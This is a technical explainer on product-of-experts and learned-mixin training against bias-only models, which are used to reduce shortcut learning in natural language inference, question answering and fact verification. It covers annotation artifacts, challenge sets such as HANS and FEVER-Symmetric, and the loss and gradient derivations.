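# Product-of-experts and learned-mixin training against a bias-only model

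## Background: known shortcuts, the test sets that expose them, and the two-stage method

Product-of-experts training is a way to train a classifier on data that contains a shortcut, a superficial pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. First, a small bias-only model learns to predict the label from the shortcut alone. The main model then trains with its class probabilities multiplied by those of the bias-only model, so it gains little by learning what the bias-only model already predicts. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone. Three groups of researchers published versions of the method in 2019, mostly for tasks that involve judging how two pieces of text relate to each other.

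### Natural language inference and its give-away words

The best-studied of these tasks is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

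These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new sentences for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, spread evenly over the three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI (MNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs draw their premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set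 from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others.

The procedure is efficient, but it leaves clues to the label in the hypotheses, since a worker who needs a false sentence can simply negate the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MNLI, compared with roughly 35% for always guessing the most common label. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69% and 55% with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and ran the same check on eight more datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI,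 the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to fit a given label.

Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in a hypothesis point to contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "instrument" point to entailment, because workers often generalised from a dog or a guitar. A clause of purpose or cause suggests a neutral hypothesis. In SNLI, "cat" signals contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some of these habits may come from the workers' instructions, in which the sample entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence ends in a clause of purpose.

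Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model does not remove the hypothesis-only shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports a test of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google and the main model in much of this literature. Trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, BERT was right on 72% of an SNLI test set and 88% of a comparable set written by GPT-4. GPT-4 apparently uses the same formulas as the crowdworkers, and uses them more regularly.

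Some theory helps explain why models take shortcuts even when a dataset doesn't force them to. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network trained on artificial data. The true label depends on whether two inputs agree, which is fairly hard to learn, while a third input almost always matches the label. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast, and that the growth of this shortcut then suppresses the true rule, even with about enough data to learn that rule in isolation. Accuracy goes to zero on examples where the third input doesn't match the label. The proof assumes that the share of such examples shrinks to zero as the number of inputs grows. For the case where the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that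 the network eventually learns the true rule too but keeps the shortcut.

### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

An in-distribution test set, drawn in the same way as the training data, cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Exposing it requires out-of-distribution data, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues took the easiest route and kept only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. These subsets of SNLI and MNLI are known as the "hard" sets. Other researchers wrote new examples.

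In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check whether NLI models rely on word overlap. They suspected that models predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and they described three rules the models might follow, each a special case of the one before.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Right | Wrong | MNLI training cases for / against |
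|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 |
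| Constituent: any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

Where the lexical overlap rule applies in the MNLI training data, it is right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 counter-examples have a negation in the premise only, which a model can handle with another shortcut. But the rule in this strict form applies to only about 2,400 of the 392,702 training pairs, so models probably learn something looser, such as "the more overlap, the more likely entailment is".

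For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the correct label and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, which prevents a model from guessing the label by plausibility. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that follows the rules will always answer "entailment", scoring 100% on the entailment half, 0% on the other half and 50% overall. The four MNLI models they tested, including BERT, came close to this pattern. Random guessing also gives 50% overall, so an overall HANS score means little without the scores for each half.

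Question answering has a related weakness. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage, and a model can often find it by locating a sentence that shares words with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) exploited this shortcut by adding one distracting sentence to the end of the passage. The resulting test data are known as Adversarial SQuAD.

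The main procedure, AddSent, first alters the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution. Next, AddSent takes a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, here "Central Park". About 50 rules then combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers repair the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer. AddSent tries each remaining sentence on the model under test and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks one of the remaining sentences at random and needs no access to the model.

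The shortcut leads to a planted wrong answer here. Jia and Liang measured the effect with F1, which scores the word overlap between the given and correct answers from 0 to 100. AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75 to 36. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop reflects ordinary mistakes, because AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts. People still scored 89.2 on AddOneSent.

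Fact verification resembles NLI, but a claim replaces the hypothesis and evidence replaces the premise. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to write claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate step, annotators labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In trials, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim other than by adding "not", so the team redesigned its interface to discourage this.

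In fact verification, models can often predict the label from the claim alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in refuted claims. BERT, given the claim and no evidence, was right 61.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) leaves out the "not enough information" label and reports a higher claim-only accuracy, 79.1%, for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. Facts learned from Wikipedia during pretraining seem to explain only a small part of this accuracy. When Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of network on the claims alone, it scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones.

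To remove the cue, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs from FEVER and wrote a counterpart to each, keeping the relation between claim and evidence but changing the fact to a contrary one. For example, the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor", paired with evidence that agrees, gets a counterpart in which both sentences call Roth American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence yields four pairs, two supported and two refuted, for a total of 956. In this test set, FEVER-Symmetric, every claim appears once with each label, so a model given only the claims cannot exceed 50% accuracy. A model also cannot rely on memorized facts, because the correct label depends on the evidence even when the evidence is false. The set has two versions, and later papers such as *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) report scores on both.

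### Why researchers did not simply delete the shortcut

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), the first of the three papers that introduced the method, explains why hiding the shortcut from the model fails. An NLI model that has learned that negation means contradiction may predict that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats", but a model that cannot see the negation cannot understand the second sentence. The problem is the relation between the negation and the label, which the crowdworkers' habits have distorted. The same goes for word overlap, which is real but fallible evidence that two sentences say the same thing.

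Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, contrast this problem with fairness research, which often aims to remove a feature such as gender from a model's internal representation, whereas the features behind dataset shortcuts are essential to the task, so a model cannot ignore them. There is some experimental support for this view. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, point to an earlier attempt to remove from an NLI model whatever allows a hypothesis-only classifier to succeed. That attempt lowered accuracy on the hard SNLI set, where a model free of the shortcut should do better.

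Deleting examples rather than features has other problems. Gururangan and colleagues considered training only on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. But if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a new shortcut replaces the old one. The model can also learn useful facts from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. A less drastic option is to keep every example but change the weights, as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER by giving extra weight to claims in which a give-away phrase occurs with an unexpected label. Product-of-experts training also keeps all the features and examples, but changes how much the main model can gain from each example.

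### Training against a frozen bias-only model

A classifier computes a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. It is zero for certainty and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. Because logarithms turn products into sums, multiplying the probabilities of two models is the same as adding their log-probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on an example is the negative log-probability of the correct label. With the scores above, it is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with a slight change in each of the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that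 lowers the loss, so the model learns nothing where the gradient is zero.

The first stage trains the bias-only model, whose class probabilities we call b. Its input depends on the shortcut. For the hypothesis-only problem, the input is only the hypothesis, and for FEVER it is only the claim. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used features that describe which words the two sentences share. For SQuAD, they used a model that picks sentences by TF-IDF, a measure of shared vocabulary that gives rare words more weight. Building a bias-only model requires knowing the shortcut in advance, but it doesn't require examples from the out-of-distribution test set.

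In the second stage, the bias-only model is frozen, and the main model reads the whole input and produces its own probabilities, p. Multiplying p by the bias-only probabilities, b, for each label and normalizing over all labels gives the combined distribution. The main model is trained to minimize the cross-entropy of this distribution. If the shortcut already gives the correct label with high confidence, the combined distribution is nearly right, so the main model learns little from that example. If the shortcut points to the wrong label, the main model has to favor the correct label strongly enough to outweigh it. After training, the bias-only model is discarded, and the main model classifies with p.

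This way of multiplying models goes back to Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002). The usual way to combine probabilistic models was to average them, but an average can never be sharper than its sharpest member, whereas a product can. If two models each give 60% to one label and 20% to each of two others, their average stays at 60%, while their product, after renormalising, gives the first label 82%. Each "expert" can thus enforce a single constraint while other experts enforce the rest. For sentences, Hinton imagined one expert for tense and another for number agreement between subject and verb.

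Hinton's experts modelled data such as images, so the renormalising sum ran over every possible data point, which made training difficult. In classification, the sum runs over only a few labels and is easy to compute. Hinton also wanted the whole product to be a good model, whereas debiasing methods include one expert to keep the other from learning the same patterns, then discard the first expert after training.

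He et al. posted their version in August 2019 under the name DRiFt, for "debias by residual fitting". They add the two models' scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Clark et al. followed in September with the "bias product", which they tested on both visual and textual question answering. They also added a variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each input. Karimi Mahabadi and Henderson wrote the third version, and Belinkov joined them for the later text. Their method trains both models at the same time instead of in two stages. As a safeguard, the bias-only model's own loss does not update any parameters it shares with the main model.

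At least one later paper uses the name "product of experts" for a method that does not multiply probabilities. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gives each SNLI example less weight the more confident the hypothesis-only model is, whether or not that model's prediction is correct. This also reduces the weight of examples that the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong, which are among those the main model learns most from under a true product of experts.

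## The product-of-experts loss and its gradient

### The loss

Let p(k) be the probability that the main model gives to label k for some input, and b(k) the probability that the bias-only model gives to it. With K labels, the combined distribution q is

q(k) = p(k) b(k) / [p(1) b(1) + p(2) b(2) + … + p(K) b(K)]

and the loss on an example with correct label y is −log q(y). Clark and colleagues write the same distribution as softmax(log p + log b).

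Suppose there are three labels, the main model gives p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the shortcut points strongly to label 1, with b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The products are 0.54, 0.015 and 0.005. Dividing by their sum, 0.56, gives q = (0.964, 0.027, 0.009). If label 1 is correct, the loss is 0.036, compared with 0.51 for training on p alone. If label 2 is correct, the loss is 3.62, compared with 1.20.

If b(k) is exactly zero, multiplying by it makes q(k) zero whatever the main model predicts, and the loss is infinite when k is the correct label. Clark and colleagues ran into such zeros in visual question answering and added a learned constant to the bias-only probabilities. For SQuAD-style question answering, they treat every position in the passage as a label and use one product for the start of the answer and another for its end. To handle several shortcuts at once, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues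 multiply in a separate bias-only model for each.

### Where the product comes from

Clark et al. split the input x into the shortcut s, meaning the features that the bias-only model reads, and the rest, r. They derive the product by assuming that s and r are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, the hypothesis should be equally likely to contain "not" whatever the rest of the sentence pair is about. He et al. make the same assumption, and also assume that the relation between r and the label stays fixed outside the training data while the relation between s and the label may change.

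The derivation takes four steps. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label".

1. With r fixed, Bayes' rule gives P(y | s, r) ∝ P(y | r) P(s | y, r).
2. Given the label, r carries no further information about s, so P(s | y, r) = P(s | y).
3. Bayes' rule, now without r, gives P(s | y) = P(y | s) P(s) / P(y).
4. P(s) is the same for every label and drops out, which leaves P(y | x) ∝ P(y | r) P(y | s) / P(y).

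The bias-only model estimates P(y | s). The desired model would estimate P(y | r), but training it directly is usually impossible because the shortcut can't be removed from a sentence pair. Clark and colleagues instead let the main model read the whole input and train the product to predict the label, which encourages the main model to take the role of P(y | r).

The divisor P(y) is the class prior, the share of each label in the training data. P(y | r) and P(y | s) both include the prior, so their product counts it twice. Suppose 80% of the examples have label 1, and neither s nor r carries any information about the label. Both factors are then (0.8, 0.2), and their product after rescaling is (0.94, 0.06), which is too confident. Dividing by the prior before rescaling gives (0.8, 0.2).

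Clark and colleagues leave the prior out of their loss for reasons that differ by task. The three MNLI labels are equally common, so the prior changes nothing. In question answering over text passages, the bias-only model picks positions in a passage and cannot easily learn a class prior. In visual question answering, a preference for common answers is part of what they want to remove. For HANS, their bias-only model distinguishes only entailment from non-entailment, which would make non-entailment twice as common as entailment, so they reweighted its training data to give both classes equal weight.

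The alternative is to keep the prior as a separate factor. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) multiply the two models' outputs by the class prior during training. Neither model then has to encode the prior, and at test time they multiply the main model's output by the prior again.

The independence assumption is strong. If the rest of the input reveals where the bias-only model is likely to be wrong, the main model can learn to cancel the bias-only model's predictions. The learned-mixin variant addresses this failure.

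### The gradient and its three regimes

The main model computes a score z(k) for each label, also called a logit, and p is the softmax of these scores. This makes log p(k) equal to z(k) minus a term that is the same for every label. That term cancels when q is rescaled, so the loss becomes

−log q(y) = −z(y) − log b(y) + log [b(1) exp z(1) + … + b(K) exp z(K)].

When one score z(k) rises slightly, the last term grows at the rate b(k) exp z(k) divided by the whole bracket, which is q(k). The term −z(y) falls at rate 1 if k is the correct label and does not change otherwise. The term log b(y) does not depend on the main model. The gradient on z(k) is therefore q(k) − 1 for the correct label and q(k) for every other label. Across all labels, the gradient is the combined distribution minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues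 obtain the same difference from Hinton's general formula for products of experts. In plain training, the gradient has p in place of q.

In the example with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the bias-only model favors label 1. If label 1 is correct, the gradient on its score is −0.036, compared with −0.4 under plain training, so the update is smaller by a factor of eleven. If label 2 is correct, the gradient on its score is −0.973, compared with −0.7, so the update is larger. The negative sign means that training raises the score.

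In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) distinguish three regimes, in which the bias-only model is confident and right, uncertain, or confident and wrong. With two labels, the gradient sizes at some typical values are as follows.

| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label | Main model gives it 5% | Main model gives it 50% | Main model gives it 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
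| 95% (confident and right) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 50% (uncertain) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5% (confident and wrong) | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

When the bias-only model is uncertain, the gradient is the same as in plain training. When it is confident and right, the main model receives little gradient from the example once it gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. When it is confident and wrong, the main model still receives a large gradient at 95%, and continues to until it is sure enough to outweigh the error. Sanh and colleagues describe this as the bias-only model shifting the range of scores in which the main model learns.

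The method depends on the training data containing examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, and Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI has them. Their bias-only model was a weak learner, a small version of BERT with 4 million parameters instead of 110 million, not designed to target any particular shortcut. They categorized 1,000 MNLI training examples that it got confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared at least five words. The largest gradients on MNLI therefore come from examples that contradict the two best-known shortcuts.

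### Why a confident bias-only model does not remove an example

The gradient vanishes only when the combined prediction gives the correct label a probability of 1. In the top left cell of the table, the bias-only model gives the correct label 95%, but the gradient is still 0.5 because the main model gives that label only 5%. Descriptions of the method often say that it drops or discounts whatever the bias-only model gets right. *Mind the Trade-off* describes the adjusted loss as giving less weight to examples that the biased model can solve, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues write that training ignores an example when the bias-only model classifies it correctly. Training ignores such an example only in the limit where b gives the correct label a probability of 1.

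The difference matters because the gradients from examples the shortcut gets right offset those from examples it gets wrong. Take a task with two equally common labels and a shortcut that points to the correct one 90% of the time. An accurate bias-only model gives 0.9 to whichever label the shortcut points to. Suppose the main model doesn't use the shortcut and has learned nothing else yet, so that p = (0.5, 0.5) and q equals b. The gradient on the score of the label the shortcut points to is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 in the 90 of every 100 examples where that label is correct, and 0.9 in the 10 where it is wrong. The total is 90 × (−0.1) + 10 × 0.9 = 0, so the many small gradients cancel the few large ones, and the main model still doesn't learn the shortcut.

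Under plain training the total would be 90 × (−0.5) + 10 × 0.5 = −40, and the main model would learn to follow the shortcut. The product loss also pushes the main model back when it moves away from this balance. If the main model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.6, q rises to 0.93 and the total becomes +3.1, which lowers the score. If it gives the label 0.4, the total is −4.3, which raises the score.

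Deleting the 90 easy examples outright would only teach the model the reverse of the shortcut, since the shortcut is wrong in the 10 that remain. He et al. tried this on SNLI by removing every training example that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, got right. They trained three main models on the remainder, and these scored between 22% and 36% on the ordinary SNLI test set. Two of the three scored below the 34% that comes from always guessing the most common label. With the same classifier as the bias-only model in a product of experts, the three scored between 62% and 85%.

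The small gradients have a drawback. Clark et al. point out that the main model has less need to solve the examples that the bias-only model handles well, which in effect reduces the training data. Ideally, they write, a method would make the main model solve those examples too, without using the shortcut. He et al. found that training converged slowly, and they ran BERT for 8 passes through the data instead of 4, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

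### What the main model converges to

For any given input, the average cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The product loss is the cross-entropy of q, so with enough data and a flexible enough main model, q approaches P(y | x), the true label probabilities in the training distribution. Since q is proportional to p times b, the optimum is

p(y) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y),

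as Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state. The formula holds whether or not the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent. Independence matters for what the quotient means. If it holds, and if b equals P(y | s), then the derivation above turns the quotient into P(y | r) / P(y). The main model's predictions then depend only on r, even though it reads s as well. Any miscalibration in b passes into p through the same division.

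Suppose again that two labels, A and B, are equally common and that the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The rest of a particular input gives A a probability of 70%. If the shortcut also points to A, the true probability of A is 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 95%. If the shortcut points to B, it is 21%. Dividing by b gives 70% for A in both cases, so the main model answers A with the same confidence whichever way the shortcut points. When the shortcut points to B, B is more likely to be correct on in-distribution data, so a main model at its optimum makes some in-distribution errors that an ordinary model would avoid.

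Because the class prior is left out, the main model ends up with P(y | r) / P(y) at this optimum, so it predicts as if all labels were equally common. In the simplest case, the class prior is itself the shortcut, and b equals the label frequencies for every input. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, train classifiers this way on data where some labels are rare. They prove that the optimum minimizes the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the labels, weighting every label equally.

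*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to shortcuts with a few distinct values, such as a background of water or land in photographs of birds. The method adds to each label's score the logarithm of how often that label and the input's background occur together. For a given background, this differs from log P(y | s) only by a constant, which cancels in the softmax, so the loss is the product loss with an accurate bias-only model. Its optimum maximizes the average accuracy over all combinations of label and background, weighted equally. The proof requires every input to have exactly one value of the shortcut, but it does not require independence given the label. For such shortcuts, the result gives a second justification for the product loss and a reason to leave out the class prior, since the version without the prior is the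 one that maximizes this balanced accuracy.

The optimum also shows why the bias-only model must not be too good. If b equals P(y | x), the quotient is the same for every label, and the ideal main model learns nothing. In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues came close to this by accident when they used an ordinary classifier, trained on the full input and with at most half as many parameters as the main model, as the bias-only model. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes near chance, probably because the smaller classifier had learned far more than the shortcut.

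### Plain training plus a regulariser

He and colleagues read the loss in another way, by taking the logarithm of q(y) apart:

−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(1) b(1) + … + p(K) b(K)] − log b(y).

The term −log p(y) is the plain training loss, and log b(y) is constant with respect to the main model. The remaining term is a regulariser. The sum in brackets is large when p and b put their probability on the same labels, so the regulariser penalizes agreement with the bias-only model, regardless of which label is correct.

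The gradient splits in the same way, with the plain loss contributing p minus the one-hot label and the regulariser contributing q − p. In the three-label example, q − p is (0.364, −0.273, −0.091), which lowers the score of label 1 and raises the other two. If label 1 is correct, the plain gradient of −0.4 on its score and the regulariser's 0.364 nearly cancel, leaving −0.036. If label 2 is correct, the gradients on its score are −0.7 and −0.273, which add up to −0.973. He et al. point out that the regulariser cancels the plain gradient completely if the bias-only model is perfectly right, and has no gradient if b is uniform, leaving only plain training.

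### The cheating-feature experiment

To test the loss against a shortcut of known strength, He and colleagues added one to SNLI. They put a label name and the word "and" in front of each hypothesis, such as "contradiction and". In the training data, the prefix contained the correct label with a set probability, called the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. In the test data, the label in the prefix was always random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

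He et al. used a hypothesis-only BERT as the bias-only model to imitate a common situation, in which researchers suspect a problem in the hypothesis but do not know what it is. The main models were BERT and two older networks, one of which ignores word order. With plain training, all three performed well at a moderate cheating rate, but their accuracy fell once the rate passed 0.6 and was down about 20% at 0.9. With the product loss, the largest drop was about 5%.

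With no planted prefix, the three main models scored 1.0 to 1.7 points lower on SNLI after training with the product loss than after plain training. He and colleagues attribute this drop to the hypothesis-only model, which also captures useful information that the main model then fails to learn fully.

They compared this with an ideal bias-only model, which assigns probability 1 to the correct label when the prefix was deliberately set to reveal it and equal probability to every label otherwise. The product loss would then be equivalent to removing the examples with deliberate prefixes and training normally on the rest. A model trained on the rest clearly outperformed one trained normally on all the examples, although its accuracy also fell at high cheating rates, where few examples remained. No bias-only model that reads only the prefix could reach this ideal, because a deliberate prefix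 looks the same as one that is right by chance. At a cheating rate of 0.9, the prefix is right about 93% of the time. An accurate bias-only model would therefore assign 93% probability to the label named by the prefix on every example, and the main model would have to learn from small and large gradients that partly cancel.

At a cheating rate of 1, every method fails. Nothing in plain training favors the real content over the prefix, since both predict the label. Under the product loss, the bias-only model predicts every label perfectly, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the main model learns nothing. He et al. conclude that the only remedy is more information, such as new or altered examples in which the shortcut fails.

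Sanh and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20,000 MNLI examples, with their weak learner as the bias-only model and a digit prefix that named either the correct label or one of the two incorrect ones. From a cheating rate of 0.6 upwards, accuracy fell faster with plain training than with the product loss. As the rate approached 1, the product loss failed too, because it still needs counter-examples to learn from and hardly any were left.

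### Weighting examples instead

A simpler way to use the bias-only model is to multiply each example's plain loss by a weight. Clark and colleagues use 1 − b(y) as a baseline, and the debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues uses its square. These weights do not depend on the main model's predictions, and because they never exceed 1, they can only shrink a gradient. The product also changes the gradient's direction, by an amount that depends on the main model's current predictions. Clark and colleagues show that this difference matters when a planted token matches the label only 3% of the time, and so rules out one label without indicating which of the other two is correct. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which makes the weights nearly equal and therefore useless. On test data with random tokens, weighting reached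 70.4% accuracy, little better than the 68.1% of plain training, while the product reached 77.3%. A model trained on random tokens from the start, used as an upper bound, reached 78.9%.

The table compares the losses on the three-label example. Its last column assumes that b is accurate and that the input contains nothing useful apart from the shortcut. A main model that ignores the shortcut should then give each label 33%.

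| Loss | Gradient on the correct score, label 1 correct | Gradient on the correct score, label 2 correct | Main model's probability for the shortcut's label at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −0.4 | −0.7 | 90% |
| Product of experts | −0.036 | −0.973 | 33% |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | −0.04 | −0.665 | 49% |
| Debiased focal loss | −0.004 | −0.632 | 9% |
| Weight 1 / b(y) | −0.44 | −14 | 33% |

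With the weight 1 − b(y), the main model still favors the shortcut's label, and with the debiased focal loss it avoids that label too much. Only the weight 1 / b(y) has the same optimum as the product, as Xiong and colleagues note. However, this weight makes one surprising example count as much as eighteen ordinary ones.

Even weights with the right optimum may achieve little in a large network, because a model that fits its training data with zero loss remains optimal under any weighting, as Menon and colleagues point out. The product instead uses b to offset the scores. When label 2 is correct in the example, its score has to exceed that of label 1 by log 18, or about 2.9, before q gives the two labels equal probability. But a network that can memorize its training data can also drive the product loss towards zero by widening the gaps between its scores, and an offset of 2.9 then matters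 less and less.

The weighting scheme that Mathew calls "product of experts" gives an input the same weight whichever label is correct, so it has the same optimum as plain training, which is 90% in the table's setting. Mathew's results on SNLI are therefore not evidence about the product loss.

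## Learned-mixin and the entropy penalty

The product-of-experts derivation assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. To see what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues planted shortcuts in MNLI. They put "0", "1" or "2" in front of every hypothesis, one token for each label, and gave the bias-only model only this token. The main model, a recurrent network, reads both sentences and every planted token.

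The three synthetic datasets differ in how an added token relates to the label. In Indicator, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In Excluder, it matches only 3% of the time. Dependent has a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, that shows whether the first is reliable. The end token is "0" in 80% of examples, where the first token matches the label 90% of the time, and "1" in the other 20%, where the first token is random. The bias-only model is not given the end token, so it is equally confident in both cases.

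The table gives the accuracy of the main model, first on out-of-distribution test data with a random first token, then on in-distribution data.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Weight 1 − b(y) | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
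| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Plain training on random tokens | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

A main model that ignores the planted tokens would score the same on both kinds of test data, so the gap between the two scores shows how much a model still relies on them. On Indicator and Excluder, the product comes within three points of the upper bound in the last row. On Dependent, it falls seven points short, and the gap between its two scores is 13 points.

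Clark and colleagues looked at the cases where the end token marks the first token as random. A main model free of the shortcut would give the label named by the first token a probability of 33% on average. The main model trained with the product gave it 22.5%. It had learned that the bias-only model is likely to be wrong in these cases, and it adjusted its own output to offset the expected error so that the combined distribution was correct. At test time the main model is used without the bias-only model, so the adjustment introduces an error.

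The formula for the optimum, p(y) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y), leads to the same conclusion. The first token is right 79% of the time across Dependent, so an accurate bias-only model gives the label the token names a probability of 79%. A main model that has learned nothing from the sentences themselves then does best by giving that label only 6% where the token is random and 55% where it is 90% reliable. The product therefore keeps some of the shortcut where the token is reliable and reverses it where the token is random, which fits the high in-distribution score. The measured 22.5% is less extreme than 6%, presumably because the real main model also uses the sentences.

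### A gate on the bias-only model

Learned-mixin lets the weight of the bias-only model vary from one input to the next. The combined distribution becomes

softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

which amounts to multiplying p(k) by b(k) raised to the power g(x). The number g(x) is the gate. At a gate of 1 the formula is the plain product, and at 0 the bias-only model drops out, which leaves plain training. Larger values make the bias-only model count for more than its own probabilities warrant.

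The gate comes from the main model's own reading of the input:

g(x) = softplus(w·h), where softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a).

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer, and w is a vector learned jointly with the main model. For question answering, Clark and colleagues instead build h from the question and the passage. Only the training loss uses the gate, so the main model runs without the gate or the bias-only model at test time.

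Softplus keeps the gate positive. A negative gate would reverse the bias-only model's preferences. With b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a gate of −1, the bias-only side of the product would become (0.06, 0.47, 0.47), which disfavors the label that the shortcut favors. To offset this, the main model would have to rely on the shortcut even more than under plain training, giving that label a probability of 97% when its true probability is 80%.

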